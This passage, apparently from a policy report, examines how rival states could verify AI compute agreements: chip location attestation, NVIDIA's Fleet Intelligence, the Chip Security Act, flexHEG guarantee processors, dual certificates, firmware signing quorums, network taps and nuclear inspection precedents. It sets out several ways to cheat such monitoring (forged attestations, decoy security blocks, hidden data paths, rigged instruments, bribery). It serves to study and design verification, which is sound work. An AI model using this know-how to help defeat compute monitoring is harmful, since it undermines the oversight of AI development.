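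China could have restricted imports of the chips because it feared a backdoor, because it wanted customers for Huawei, or for both reasons. President Trump gave the second explanation after visiting Beijing in May. The restrictions are not evidence about what is inside the chips.

### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

Since the summons, NVIDIA has released software that can help locate its chips, with the aim of catching smugglers who move restricted chips into China through third countries. The usual method depends on attestation, as Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy explains in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, the chip replies with its authenticated identity, and the server measures how long the reply takes.

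If *t* is the round-trip time and *v* the speed of the signal, the chip can be no farther away than:

distance = *v* × *t* / 2

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. An operator can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make the signal travel faster. The check fails if someone has copied the chip's key to a machine near the server, which can then answer in the chip's place. It also fails if the server's owner misreports the time. TRT World reported in December 2025 that NVIDIA runs the servers in its version.

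That month NVIDIA presented its fleet-monitoring software as an optional service that customers would install themselves. The software could read data from the GPUs but not change their settings, and NVIDIA planned to publish its source code. The company repeated that its GPUs contained no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. The product, now called Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in 2026. According to NVIDIA, it also checks each chip's integrity daily or on demand. The GPU signs its measurements under NVIDIA's root of trust, and NVIDIA's own attestation service verifies them. This check works on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but not on Hopper chips such as the H20.

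In November 2026 NVIDIA reportedly made enrolment in the software, which had been optional, a condition of official partner status for cloud companies in Southeast Asia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November it announced a wider requirement for "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. The software already monitored more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* (Eastland) reports that the software can track chips for US government audits.

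The change, which took less than a year, weakens the distinction NVIDIA relied on in its denial. A company that has to install the software to keep its supply of chips has less control over it than a phone owner has over "find my phone". None of this amounts to a kill switch, though, and customers can read the published program before they run it.

American law may soon require something similar. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, with a companion bill in the House of Representatives, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026. It would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced AI chips sent abroad. Chipmakers would also have to notify the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users (The Standard, *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI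 chips*). The bill would also order a study of additional safeguards against misuse and theft (Asianet Newsable, *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*).

In early December 2026 the Act was close to becoming law. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill already contained it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland reports that congressional leaders then agreed to attach it to the final version, which both chambers still had to pass.

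For a Chinese official, the Act would be better evidence than the H20 allegation, because it would write a duty to report to Washington into published law. Publication also limits the damage, because a buyer can read the law, examine the mechanism and decide whether to accept it, which Crypto AG's customers could not do.

### A national root and the rival's view of it

Critics propose that a state certify its own chips. Hygon, a Chinese processor company, has done this for its server processors. Its early models used a design licensed from the American company AMD through joint ventures formed in 2016. AMD's system for protecting virtual machines had a root key at the top, followed by a signing key, a key for each chip, and a platform key that signed reports. Hygon kept this structure but replaced AMD's root key with its own and used Chinese national cryptographic algorithms.

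A Chinese ministry can therefore check a Hygon server without asking AMD, and an American court could not obtain a signing key for that server from AMD. Even for China the remedy is limited, because AMD's engineers designed the original processor core and a new certificate would not remove any circuit hidden in that design. Most states have no company like Hygon, so for them a national root would mean adding their own certificates to someone else's chips.

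In the United States, the same certificates offer little reassurance. The US Commerce Department placed Hygon on its export blacklist in 2019. Congress went further in December 2022. Section 5949 of that year's defence act bars federal agencies from buying products that contain chips from three Chinese manufacturers, SMIC, YMTC and CXMT, starting in December 2027. Like Beijing's notices about the H20, the ban is a precaution, not a finding that the chips contain backdoors.

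Under an agreement on AI, Washington would have to trust reports from Chinese chips even if it avoided using the chips itself. Morgan Stanley expects Chinese companies to supply 86 per cent of China's AI chip market by 2030, according to Antena 3. If those chips carry Chinese certificates, Beijing could order a domestic company to certify GPUs that do not exist, without having to bribe a foreign employee or steal a key.

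A national root therefore protects a state from its suppliers, but it makes that state's reports less convincing to everyone else. If two states both applied the critics' rule strictly, neither could accept the other's attestations.

One possible solution is to require both states to sign each chip's certificate. The Ritual essay points out that running the same program with several operators helps integrity, because one honest operator is enough to expose a false result, but weakens confidentiality, because each additional holder of a secret could leak it. A certificate concerns integrity, so a second state's signature would help guard against certificates for chips that don't exist. It would not help against a flaw hidden in hardware that only one side had designed, so some researchers want rivals to design the security hardware together.

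## The case for hardware that rivals design and check together

Supporters of joint development want two rival states to agree on the security hardware before anyone makes it. Engineers from both sides would read the whole design, inspectors from both would watch production, and neither government could change the firmware alone. Each state would then have its own grounds for believing the other's reports, even if it distrusted the manufacturer.

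Harack and colleagues point to a precedent in arms control, where American and Soviet technical teams worked together on nuclear verification during the Cold War. But a leading AI chip has tens of billions of transistors, too many for two teams that distrust each other to check together. The main proposals therefore put a much smaller security processor beside the AI chip and focus the checking on that processor.

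### A processor small enough for both sides to read

The most detailed proposal is flexHEG, which *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) sets out for ARIA, a British research funding agency. Each AI chip would share a sealed enclosure with a guarantee processor, a small open-source processor that sits between the chip and everything outside. The guarantee processor can read the data and instructions that pass through it, encrypt them, and sign statements about them. If sensors detect an attempt to open the enclosure, a separate circuit erases the secrets inside, including the signing key. This circuit does not take commands from the guarantee processor, so nobody can set it off remotely.

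The arrangement moves the root of trust from NVIDIA's key in the GPU to the guarantee processor's key, so a verifier could treat the GPU as a black box. This works only if the guarantee processor sits on the only data path to the AI chip. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) calls this design an interlock.

They show how interlocks could measure a training run spread over many chips. Each interlock keeps a list of the chips whose work could have influenced its own chip's data, with the number of operations each has done. It sends this list with any data it passes on. The receiving interlock merges the list with its own and keeps the higher figure where a chip appears in both. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. A's list now shows 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, a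 total of 3,000. A single running total could have counted A's work twice and reached 5,000. For a cluster of a million chips, the list would take about 30 megabytes.

The interlock still has to determine how many operations its own chip has done, and it can't observe them directly. It could read the chip's performance counters, examine the programs sent to the chip, or estimate the number from the chip's power use. A verifier that distrusts the chip's designer should discount the counters, because the designer built them, and give more weight to power readings from other equipment.

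### Getting to a design that both sides accept

The quickest route is to adapt a commercial security design and have international experts review it. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, doubt that this would be enough. Companies often entangle their security features with the rest of a proprietary chip and rush products to market with less testing than a treaty would need. Reviewers can also miss a weakness that someone planted deliberately, as many people concluded from Dual_EC_DRBG.

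The alternative is a new design in which engineers from both sides justify every choice to each other. The history of DES, a cipher that the US government adopted in 1977, shows why the reasons matter. Outsiders suspected for years that the NSA had weakened it, partly because nobody would explain how IBM had chosen the cipher's internal tables. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of the designers, revealed that the tables protected against an attack that IBM and the NSA had known about and kept secret. The cipher's key was too short, but that weakness was visible to everyone. A joint team could settle questions like the one about the tables before the design was final, and drop any choice that one side could not explain.

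Rival blocs that can't cooperate even this far could each make their own guarantee processor to a shared specification. All data would pass through both processors, and the device would lock if their outputs ever differed. A false statement from one processor would fail unless the other produced it too. Countries outside both blocs could rely on the device as long as the blocs did not collude. Aarne and Petrie think the proposal could survive a rise in security costs from, for example, 5 to 10 per cent of the cost of the AI chip. The circuit that compares the outputs would still need an enclosure that both sides trust, so they suggest nesting several enclosures, each from a different bloc. Duplication also lets either bloc disable the device by making its own processor disagree.

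Each bloc could make the enclosures that protect its rival's chips, since it would have a strong incentive to build ones the rival could not open. Aarne and Petrie reject this arrangement for the guarantee processor, because a hidden flaw there could let its designer restrict the rival's chips.

The factory must also build the agreed design without changes. Aarne and Petrie propose locking the production machines to that design, so that making anything else would require an international representative's authorisation. Each major bloc would keep someone on site. A party other than the manufacturer would test every guarantee processor, and specialists would examine about one in a thousand finished devices much more closely. Customers would receive devices at random, so a conspirator who got a compromised batch past these checks could not arrange to buy it.

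### Why leading AI chips stay outside the trusted part

Harack and colleagues propose mutual verification of hardware and code. The prover needs this verification as much as the verifier does, because a device that inspects the prover's computations could also be used to steal them. Both states therefore examine the checking equipment and the program it runs, while the data that passes through stays secret. They start with the hardware, because attestation from a processor that neither has examined would give them no reason to trust the result. Once both have established what the processor is, they can use attestation to confirm what code it runs.

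Harack and colleagues also favour open development, so that outside researchers can attack the design before a state depends on it. They suggest paying large rewards for finding flaws and raising the rewards with each new version.

Leading-edge AI chips are a poor fit for this process. NVIDIA and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that dominates advanced chip manufacturing, stay ahead partly through trade secrets. A rival state that watched production closely enough to verify it might learn those secrets, and Harack and colleagues expect both the companies and their home governments to resist. Checking finished chips instead would destroy them, so inspectors could check only a sample. They could then miss an altered chip, and a single one could be enough to cause harm, for instance by leaking unencrypted data from all the chips around it.

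The trusted components therefore have to be simpler, and probably slower. They would watch the traffic between groups of AI chips instead of what happens inside each one. If the two states can't agree on even one such component, Harack and colleagues suggest installing two independently designed ones on the same connection. Both would send out hashes of the traffic, and only the prover's device would keep a readable copy. A mismatch between the hashes would alert both sides, and a third device from a country that both find credible would help show which device was at fault.

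### What Caliptra and OpenTitan publish

Two open projects have already published much of what a joint design would need. Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA announced in 2022, is a block of circuitry that a manufacturer can build into a larger chip as its root of trust. It derives its keys using the DICE pattern. Anyone can download its circuit description, permanent start-up code, firmware and tests. OpenTitan, which Google and the British non-profit lowRISC launched in 2019, offers similar material for a complete security chip. In early 2025 Google announced that the Taiwanese company Nuvoton had begun producing the chip.

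Neither project publishes everything in the finished product. A company that adopts Caliptra supplies the device's secret, the fuses, the physical source of random numbers, the layout, and the wiring to the rest of the chip. The company also runs the certificate authority that certifies the device. OpenTitan's public files omit proprietary parts such as the flash memory and some analogue circuits. A rival state could read nearly all of the logic without knowing who else had a copy of the device's secret.

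One feature of Caliptra does suit a treaty. Its start-up code checks the manufacturer's signature on new firmware and can also require the owner's. An owner could therefore block an update that the manufacturer had signed under government orders, but could not make the manufacturer sign a better one.

Petrie and colleagues suggest extending Caliptra or OpenTitan into a guarantee processor. Their use in AI chips is less advanced. NVIDIA helped found Caliptra, but its Hopper and Blackwell GPUs attest through proprietary NVIDIA processors. It is not clear that any AI accelerator now on sale relies on either project. In 2025, Baker and colleagues still listed getting heavily vetted open designs into leading AI chips as an unsolved problem.

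### Two certificates for one key

Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party watching production publish its own table of device keys, so that outsiders can compare the tables. A stricter rule would require two certificates for every device.

Suppose the United States and China both have inspectors at a plant that makes guarantee processors. Each new device generates a key pair internally and gives out the public key. The American inspector sends the device a random number, checks the signature that comes back, and certifies the public key. The Chinese inspector repeats the test with separate equipment and issues a second certificate. A report from the device then counts only if both inspectors have certified its key.

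This rule would defeat the forgery described earlier, in which a server stood in for 2,000 missing GPUs. An official in Washington could order false American certificates, but the invented devices would have no Chinese ones. A thief would need both governments' signing keys. If the chance of stealing each was 5 per cent and the thefts were independent, the chance of stealing both would be 0.25 per cent (0.05 × 0.05). It would be higher if both inspectors used the same brand of signing equipment or kept it in the same room.

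A forger could still exploit careless testing. A hidden cable might carry the random number to a server, whose key would then receive two genuine certificates. So each inspector has to isolate the device during the test, using equipment from their own government.

Like a single state's certificate, the pair does not protect against copied keys, a backdoor that both design teams missed, or chips that never went through the plant. If the two governments collude, they can certify whatever they like, which is a risk for third countries that depend on the same agreement.

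The states also need joint control over firmware updates, because a device with two certificates will still sign false reports if someone installs firmware that produces them.

### Who can change the firmware

Petrie and Aarne give a short program for approving updates. The device hashes the proposed firmware, goes through the accompanying signatures, counting each authorised signer once, and accepts the update if at least *k* of the *n* authorised signers have approved it. Minor changes could need fewer signatures than major ones, and an update could itself change the list of signers. Depending on the configuration, the chip's owner, a few governments, or a larger quorum of states could control updates.

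If an update needs signatures from *k* of *n* signers, *k* colluding signers can approve a bad update, and *n* − *k* + 1 can block a good one by refusing to sign. Raising *k* therefore makes it harder to approve a bad update but easier to block a good one.

| Authorised signers | Signatures required | Signers needed to pass a bad update | Signers needed to block a good one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
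| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

With only two signers, either rival can block a fix for a security flaw. Extra signers help if they are independent, but three close allies could control a five-member group that requires three signatures.

Petrie and colleagues describe an option in which the guarantee processor blocks its AI chip unless it receives an update every three months or so. A state could then shut down its rival's data centres by withholding its signature from the updates, which is close to what the Chinese regulator feared from the H20. Petrie and Aarne consider adding a fallback version that nobody can revoke and that runs the chips at reduced speed, but nobody could then fix a flaw in that version without the users' cooperation.

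An agreement that only needs evidence can omit this enforcement. Owners would install updates when they chose, and each report would show the verifier which version was running.

Harack and colleagues would extend shared control to finished AI models. The prover's hardware would encrypt a new model with one key from each state, and the prover could not use the model until the verifier had finished its checks and released its key. This would give the prover a strong incentive to cooperate, but the verifier could abuse the arrangement by inventing reasons for delay.

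### How long it would take

The timetable depends mostly on whether the new hardware goes inside the AI chip or beside it. Scher and Thiergart (2024) judged in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that engineers could probably design and test one version of flexHEG in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. They assume substantial political will, so their estimate is better read as a measure of engineering difficulty than as a forecast.

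Petrie and Aarne estimate that integrated hardware would displace older chips 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts work on it. Changing all the leading chip designs would take 1 to 4 years, and older chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to stop being useful for frontier AI development. If work began in January 2027, this would happen between late 2030 and late 2034.

Petrie and Aarne favour a retrofit because they wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for a wave of data-centre construction. They would prefer to put it in the network interface controller, which connects AI chips to the wider data-centre network. Companies other than the chip's designer can replace this part, and Amazon already uses its own.

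They expect an outside group to need between $10 million and $100 million to build a working version, including the 10 to 40 person-years needed to design the guarantee processor. In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, Ammann and Dalrymple propose a three-year programme, costing about $30 million, to produce a mature prototype that industry would turn into a product. The flexHEG prototype that Petrie and Aarne described in 2025 was much more modest. It measured a chip's power use from outside and did not control its data.

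### Trade secrets, cost and speed

Chip companies would object to showing their designs to a rival state. The usual solution, and a good one, is for both sides to examine only the guarantee processor and treat the AI chip as a black box. But tamper protection raises a similar problem for governments. Petrie and Aarne mention rumours of secret American work on better defences than any company sells. A government with such methods would have to teach them to its rival or settle for a weaker enclosure.

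Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that AI developers would tolerate a cost increase of 1 to 2 per cent in ordinary circumstances, 5 per cent to satisfy regulations, and 20 per cent with high-level political support. The duplicated processors that the two researchers propose for rivals who can't work together would therefore need more than ordinary regulatory pressure to be adopted.

Speed is a harder problem. A slow guarantee processor need not delay an AI chip if it only checks samples of the work, but an interlock has to handle everything that passes. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all traffic between an H100 and its main memory would take computing power equal to about 11 per cent of the GPU's. The figure falls to 3 per cent for the fast links between GPUs and 0.5 per cent for the slower connection to the rest of the computer. An interlock placed farther from the chip therefore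 needs less computing power, but less of the computation passes through it. Even there it must be fast, since modern network controllers handle up to 800 gigabits per second. Harack and colleagues leave open whether both states could trust hardware that fast.

### A genuine block wired in as a decoy

An open security block can match its published design exactly and still reveal little about the chip around it. A manufacturer could build a perfect copy of Caliptra into a GPU and feed it the hash of the approved firmware while a hidden processor ran something else. This could work because, in some configurations, Caliptra records measurements that other parts of the chip have taken. Inspectors who compared the block with the public design would find nothing wrong, and its reports would carry valid signatures.

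The interlock is the best available reply because, if a guarantee processor sits on the AI chip's only data path, the chip receives no work without it. The guarantee processor can also encrypt outgoing data so that only other approved guarantee processors can read it, which would prevent a chip wired around its interlock from joining a training run with compliant chips. Petrie and Aarne would like the guarantee processor to have about 1/192 of the computing power of a Blackwell GPU, enough to repeat the work of one of the GPU's 192 main computing units and compare the results.

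But someone still has to establish that there is only one path. A GPU's designer could add an undocumented connection, and a group of GPUs joined by such connections would not need compliant partners. Retrofitted processors are easier to disconnect than integrated ones. Petrie and Aarne also warn that an attacker might falsify what a retrofitted processor reads from the GPU's memory, since the data may pass through several other components first. Harack and colleagues note that even on a properly monitored path, a prover might hide information in the least significant digits of ordinary outputs.

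Joint design is therefore more convincing for the guarantee processor than for its connection to the AI chip. Inspectors can trace cables and circuit boards far more easily than transistors, so both states have a reason to put the interlock outside the chip's package, where they can see what it connects to.

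## The case for moving trust to inspectors and simple devices

Joint design would still require both states to trust the same processor. Some researchers doubt that rivals will ever agree on one, and would instead treat every chip in the prover's data centre as potentially dishonest. The verifier would monitor the chips from outside by checking the data on their cables and the power they draw. It would have to trust a few simple devices, some computers of its own, and the people who install and guard them.

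Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* sets out a detailed plan of this kind. It is a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, and nobody has yet built the whole system. Cankaya wants researchers to put far less effort into developing AI chips and general-purpose processors that two rivals could both trust. Cankaya argues that nuclear arms control researchers have pursued mutually trusted electronics for three decades and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

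### Recording the traffic and checking it later

Cankaya's system puts a group of AI servers behind a physical boundary that data can cross only on monitored optical fibres. A network tap on each fibre hashes the passing traffic and sends the hashes to the verifier. The hashes don't reveal the traffic, but they would expose any later change to the prover's records.

The verifier later chooses some of the hashes at random, and the prover must produce the matching traffic in a sealed auditing room at its own site. Computers in the room rerun the AI work that supposedly produced the traffic, then check that the results match and that the work followed the rules, such as by using only models on an approved list. If everything is in order, the verifier learns little more than which hashes passed.

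A modest number of checks can be enough. If a fraction *p* of the records breaks the rules and the verifier checks *n* of them at random, then:

chance of finding a violation = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If one record in a thousand breaks the rules, 3,000 checks give a 95 per cent chance of finding a violation, whether the site handles a million requests or a billion. This assumes that a check never misses a violation and that the prover can't route traffic around the taps.

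To keep its cheating secret, a state has to pass these checks every time. But a software fault or a cosmic ray flipping a bit can also cause a failed check, and a dishonest prover could always blame one of these. Cankaya therefore wants the parties to agree in advance on a procedure for investigating each failure and attributing it to error or malice.

### Two sides watching one fibre

The tap belongs to the verifier and handles the prover's secrets, so the prover has reason to fear that it could leak them. An optical splitter therefore gives the prover an exact copy of everything the tap sends. The prover recomputes the hashes from its own record of the traffic, so it would notice any extra data in that copy. The tap sends no timestamps, because their last digits could carry a hidden message.

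The light could also carry a message in small changes of timing or wavelength. The prover therefore passes the signal through its own relay, which converts the light to an electrical signal and then emits new light. Because the relay could alter the hashes, the verifier needs a way to check its output. A second splitter returns a copy of the relayed signal to the tap, which compares it with the signal it sent.

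Both sides have to trust the splitters, but a splitter can be as simple as two glass fibres fused together. It contains no logic, and either side can examine it under a microscope. Each side has to trust only its own processors. The auditing room holds three sets of computers, one from a supply chain that the prover trusts, one from the verifier's and one from a third party's. All three receive the same data, and nothing leaves the room unless their outputs match. The verifier's computer could still leak one bit at a time through deliberate mismatches, so the parties would limit how many mismatches they tolerate before investigating.

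All of this depends on guards, because someone could run a second cable around a tap. Cankaya therefore assumes continuous monitoring of the perimeter, the taps' cables, and everyone who enters the building. Seals on the equipment would be only an extra layer of defence.

Much of the engineering remains undone. Cankaya knows of no commercial tap that does the hashing, and leaves open how to install the taps securely and how to power them. Training is harder to monitor than answering users' requests because it moves far more data between chips. Baker and colleagues warn that tapping all that traffic would require redesigning proprietary networking hardware. Taps also help little with encrypted traffic unless the prover shares the key.

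### Machines that the verifier bought itself

Baker and colleagues also describe a method that doesn't need taps. The verifier reruns random segments of the training the prover declared, and uses power meters to check whether the declared work accounts for everything the chips did. One meter per server rack might be enough if the verifier accepts larger errors, but greater accuracy could require one per chip.

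The reruns could take place in a trusted cluster, a small group of computers that the verifier supplies, guards and operates to protect the integrity of the result. The prover protects its secrets by controlling the space around the cluster. It blocks radio signals and unapproved wires, and checks that operators don't leave with storage devices.

A verifier can secure these machines more easily than the prover's AI chips because the prover never has unsupervised access to them. Baker and colleagues point out that the verifier can add its own defences against tampering, and can use ordinary processors and network chips from suppliers it trusts even if the AI chips come from elsewhere. It can also run the same test on several kinds of hardware and compare the results. If it finds a flaw, it has to repair only a small cluster, whereas replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120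 billion. The verifier could also buy its machines through intermediaries, so that a dishonest manufacturer wouldn't know which units to alter.

Buying the machines does not protect against a backdoor in every chip of a given model. To reproduce the prover's results, the verifier may want the same model of chip as the prover, and the prover's own companies may have designed it. Baker and colleagues suggest that the prover convert its code to run on hardware the verifier prefers. The verifier could also emulate the chip in software, but one expert they interviewed estimated the overhead at around 10,000 times.

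Cankaya would let an untrusted AI chip do the heavy calculation without giving it the answer the prover has claimed. A small trusted computer then compares the chip's answer with the claimed one. Without the claimed answer, a rigged chip can't simply repeat it. But the prover supplies the inputs to the calculation, so a prover that had also rigged the chip's design could hide the false answer in those inputs. Running the same work on a chip from a different designer would help expose this.

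### Whoever had the instrument last

A trusted cluster or a tap must satisfy two parties with opposite fears. Nuclear inspectors have worked on this problem since the 1990s. They need to measure an object's radiation to confirm that it is a real warhead, but the full measurement would reveal how the weapon works. So they use an information barrier, a device that processes the measurement internally and displays only a pass or a fail.

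The inspectors have to authenticate the instrument, which means checking that its result reflects the object being measured. The host, which owns the weapon, has to certify the instrument by confirming that it leaks no secrets. Each side wants to be the last to examine it in private. A host with the last turn could install a switch that forces a pass. Alexander Glaser, a physicist quoted in Princeton University's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019), warned that an owner who builds the machine and controls the inspection "can design a machine that always gives you a green light". Inspectors with the last turn could add a hidden transmitter.

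MacArthur, Hauck and Thron propose a solution in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (2012). All three worked at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory.

1. Both sides develop the instrument together, and neither may include a part that the other doesn't fully understand.
2. The host certifies several identical copies.
3. The inspectors choose one copy at random for the inspection and one or more others to take home. Any remaining copies go into storage under joint seal.
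4. At home, the inspectors take their copies apart and compare them with the agreed design.
5. Both sides test the chosen copy at the host's site.
6. They use it for the inspection.

The host still has the last private look at every copy, but it can't know which one the inspectors will use.

### The odds of picking a rigged copy

Suppose the host prepares ten copies and rigs one. The inspectors pick one of the ten to use and another to take apart. They have a 10 per cent chance of using the rigged copy and a 10 per cent chance of dismantling it. Otherwise it goes into storage unnoticed.

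The host can improve its odds by rigging more copies. If it rigs *k* of *N* copies and the inspectors dismantle *m*, the chance that they use a rigged copy and dismantle only honest ones is:

(*k* / *N*) × C(*N* − *k*, *m*) / C(*N* − 1, *m*)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. With ten copies and one dismantled, the host does best by rigging five, which gives it a 28 per cent chance of success (5/10 × 5/9).

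| Copies | Dismantled | Host's best number to rig | Chance the fraud works undetected | Chance that inspectors find a rigged copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 5 | 28% | 50% |
| 10 | 4 | 2 | 11% | 67% |
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 10% | 90% |
| 100 | 9 | 10 | 4% | 63% |

However many copies in a batch of *N* the inspectors dismantle, the host still has at least a 1 in *N* chance of cheating undetected, because the inspectors may use the one copy it rigged. Repeated inspections reduce the chance further. If inspectors dismantle nine of ten copies each time, a host that cheats at two separate inspections has a 1 per cent chance of succeeding at both without being caught.

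These odds assume that dismantling a rigged copy reveals the change, and that nobody swaps the chosen copy before the inspection. Random selection can't expose a weakness in the shared design, because every copy would have it and would match the drawings. MacArthur and colleagues don't calculate odds, and they caution that "the operational practicalities are not well understood".

For AI, the roles could be reversed, with the verifier supplying the taps and the prover choosing which to dismantle. A large site might need many taps at once, which makes it harder for the prover to find rigged ones. If the verifier brought 1,000 taps and hid transmitters in ten, a prover that dismantled 100 at random would have a 35 per cent chance of missing all ten. The prover would still need splitters and relays to limit what a rigged tap could send.

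### What Britain and Norway learned

In 2007 Britain, a nuclear-armed state, began to practise inspections with Norway, which has no nuclear weapons. They invented a nuclear-armed country, Torland, and one without nuclear weapons, Luvania. Norway played Torland in the first two exercises. In 2009 the British team, as Luvania, monitored the dismantlement of a pretend weapon, according to slides published by Japan's atomic energy agency, JAEA (2016).

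Norway and the United Kingdom swapped roles in December 2010 for an exercise at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2015) reports that limits on access badly hampered the inspectors. The British hosts were told to put security first and to wait for requests rather than offer help. They gave the inspectors no building plans and would not discuss how the weapon container was built. The inspectors could not tell whether material might leave by another route or whether the host could fool the radiation detector. Fire and explosives rules also reduced their inspection time. They left without a workable plan for future inspections.

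The UK government (2012) reported that the host also insisted on supplying and operating the equipment, although it agreed to random selection and later inspection of that equipment. The two countries concluded that a state can admit foreign inspectors to sensitive sites without giving up its secrets, but that both sides should settle the procedures in detail beforehand. A prover could frustrate inspectors of a data centre in the same way, by withholding floor plans and network diagrams and then citing safety rules.

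The same partnership built an information barrier from standard commercial parts. The device checks whether the ratio of two kinds of plutonium in a sample exceeds an agreed threshold. The team tested it on plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012, improved the analysis, and tested it again on reference samples in 2014. The device could confirm weapons-grade plutonium in a laboratory, but Norway and the United Kingdom regard it as a research tool and expect difficulties in using it for real inspections. Their success shows that two countries can build such an instrument together, but because both are NATO allies, it is weaker evidence of whether the United States and China would believe its results.

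### A processor from the 1970s

By 2019, after about thirty years of work, nobody had demonstrated an information barrier that satisfied both a host and an inspector. Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, blamed a lack of trust in the electronics. They built an instrument around an Apple IIe home computer, whose 6502 processor was designed in the 1970s and has 4,237 transistors, compared with billions in modern processors.

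They give two reasons to trust such an old chip. It has so little computing power that hiding a function in it would be extremely difficult. It is also implausible that someone in the 1970s planted a flaw to defeat an inspection system nobody had yet imagined, and that the flaw has gone unnoticed ever since. Enthusiasts have photographed the chip, reconstructed its whole circuit and built a working copy from individual transistors.

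The instrument counts gamma rays in twelve energy bands and compares the counts with a template from an item already known to be genuine. If *M* is the measured count in a band and *T* is the template's count, the instrument adds up (*M* − *T*)² / *T* over the twelve bands. A high total means the objects differ. Kütt and Glaser took 150 measurements of a cobalt source that stood in for a genuine warhead, and 150 of the same source with a little caesium added. Each measurement took two to three minutes, and the totals clearly separated the two objects.

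This showed that a very simple computer can do the job, though it was tested only on laboratory sources, never on a warhead. Kütt and Glaser left to future work how an inspector would confirm that the chip is an unaltered 6502, since whoever had the computer last could have replaced the old chip with a modern imitation. They suggested comparing high-resolution X-ray images with the known circuit, or establishing the chip's age.

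Such a processor is far too slow to serve as a network tap. Even if it read one byte every cycle, a 6502 at 1 megahertz would handle 8 million bits per second, about a hundred-thousandth of what the fastest network controllers carry. It would be better suited to a small job in the auditing room, such as checking that short answers from three larger computers agree.

### The people in the building

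How a treaty recruits its inspectors affects whether the host suspects them of spying. UNSCOM, the United Nations mission that searched Iraq for banned weapons in the 1990s, borrowed most of its staff from governments. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the mission to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. Its successor, UNMOVIC, employed its staff directly, which weakened their ties to their home governments. Direct employment would be harder for AI inspections, since many of the people who understand large data centres work for companies that compete with the ones they would inspect.

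Bribery threatens both sides. The prover might pay an inspector to ignore an unrecorded cable, and the verifier might pay a guard to smuggle a model out. Cankaya suggests that the prover could require teams from diverse backgrounds whose members watch one another. Suppose one inspector in five would accept a bribe and the others would report it. A prover that had to bribe a whole team of three would succeed 0.8 per cent of the time (0.2³) and be exposed otherwise. It would succeed more often if the three shared an employer or a grievance.

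As with a program run by several operators, adding people makes false reports easier to catch but secrets harder to keep. The prover usually protects its secrets by escorting inspectors everywhere, as states have done for decades in nuclear arms control. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that bribery could defeat such precautions, but note that a company already accepts the risk that its own data centre staff could be bribed.

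Inspectors can also grow too comfortable with their hosts. Norway and the United Kingdom distinguish trust in the other side from confidence in one's own ability to detect cheating, and warn that people can mistake one for the other. Rotating inspectors between sites would reduce this risk, but frequent rotation would also make them less likely to notice changes at a site, because they would know each site less well.

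A host can expel inspectors, as North Korea did at the end of 2002. In a system based on taps, the verifier could no longer be sure without guards that the taps were still in place. Expulsion is impossible to hide, however, and Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could define a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself. A state can also reject inspectors selectively, as Iran did in September 2023 when it barred several of the International Atomic Energy Agency's most experienced inspectors but continued to admit others. A treaty on AI would need to limit how many inspectors a state can reject and specify how quickly the inspectorate can replace them.

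### Chips outside the inspected sites

The most serious objection is that inspectors and taps reveal nothing about a data centre that the verifier doesn't know exists. A prover could cooperate fully at every declared site and train a forbidden model somewhere else. The margin for error is small because the activity that concerns Baker and colleagues can involve only thousands of chips running for months. They cite an estimate that NVIDIA would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024. If a verifier lost track of 1 per cent of 2 million, 20,000 would be missing.

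They propose tracking random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction, with inspections and perhaps cameras to confirm where each chip is and who owns it. Chips sold before an agreement would be harder to trace. To find untraced chips, a verifier would again depend on people. It could interview staff, use its own intelligence services, or offer rewards and anonymity to employees who report a secret site. These methods need little new technology, but how well they work depends on how many people know about the secret site and how loyal those people are.

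Attestation is no better than inspectors at finding undeclared chips, so the possibility of such chips is not a reason to prefer it. That possibility does weaken the claim that a verifier need not trust the prover's chips at all, because the verifier still needs a reliable count of them, and that count has to begin at the factories that make them.

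## Does the verifier have to ask the vendor?

A state that accepts signed reports from NVIDIA's GPUs can send each report to the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS), which returns a signed verdict, or it can check the reports on its own computer. A state that distrusts American companies has good reason to use its own computer, but this reduces NVIDIA's power less than it might seem.

### Two ways to check the same report

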